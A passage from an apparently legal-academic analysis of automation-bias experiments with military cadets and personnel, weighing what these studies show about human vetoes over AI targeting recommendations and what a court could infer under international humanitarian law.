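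In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, which are closer to what a court would want to know.

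The difference may come from the cadets' training or from timing, since the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The study cannot separate the two. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the correctness of the advice was random.

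Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. That figure probably overstates aversion. They analysed 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include cases where the advice merely confirmed an answer the cadet had already given.

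In another experiment with cadets, AI labels made no detectable difference to their decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers in Australia 12 short films through the sights of a simulated remote-controlled gun. In each film, a stranger carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera approached friendly soldiers, and the trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The AI labels on the objects were correct in some films, wrong in others and absent from the rest. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as Holbrook and colleagues found.

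The trainees could see the rifle or the camera, whereas the participants in the robot experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol. Participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (49 per cent on average) than those who did not (66 per cent). People seem to defer to a machine mainly when they have little evidence of their own. This suggests that what an operator can see matters at least as much as the operator's presence.

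*Black Box Warfare* comes closest to real targeting. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, summarises its two experiments, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a military targeting tool. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when software did, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this context, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

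The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It does not show that they catch the machine's mistakes, since someone can be less willing to approve a strike without noticing that the target is a civilian. The effect of the extra detail also doesn't prove that decisions improved. The detail may only have made people as ready to trust the software as they already were to trust an officer.

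### From the laboratory to a commander

Experiments on untrained volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found that many of the experiments showing this bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. A trained targeting officer has more reason than a paid volunteer to check a recommendation.

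Other conditions of war could make the problem worse. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, and time pressure appeared to make its effects more severe. The study imposed a countdown, whereas time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases waiting, much as it does for officers with thousands of names to review. None of the military experiments reproduced a long shift, an impatient superior or recent deaths in the operator's unit.

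Even modest differences between operators can greatly change the risk of a mistaken strike. In the earlier example of munitions searching a road for six hours, the operator vetoed 80 per cent of false matches, which left a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike. If the operator vetoed only half, the chance would be about 63 per cent. A planner who relies on a human veto to make a launch acceptable therefore needs evidence of how well the veto works, preferably from trials with the same screen, workload and time limit.

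An experiment in which cadets gave way to wrong advice in 8 per cent of their answers cannot establish whether a particular officer checked a particular target carefully. Records of the actual decision would be better evidence. If they showed that an operator approved 200 recommendations in a row, took about eight seconds over each and never opened the supporting intelligence, a court could infer that the supervision was mostly nominal. If other analysts were free that day, the court could also find that a proper check was feasible and that the force had breached its duty to verify the targets. If the state claimed it had no reason to expect such behaviour, the experiments would help to rebut that claim.

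The court could not determine from these facts whether IHL requires a supervisor for a weapon that works well without one. The ICRC cites the supervision of ship and vehicle defences as a way armed forces already limit autonomous weapons to help comply with the law. But, as with the two navies in the earlier example, the court could not tell from an operator's logbook whether the navy had posted the operator out of legal duty.
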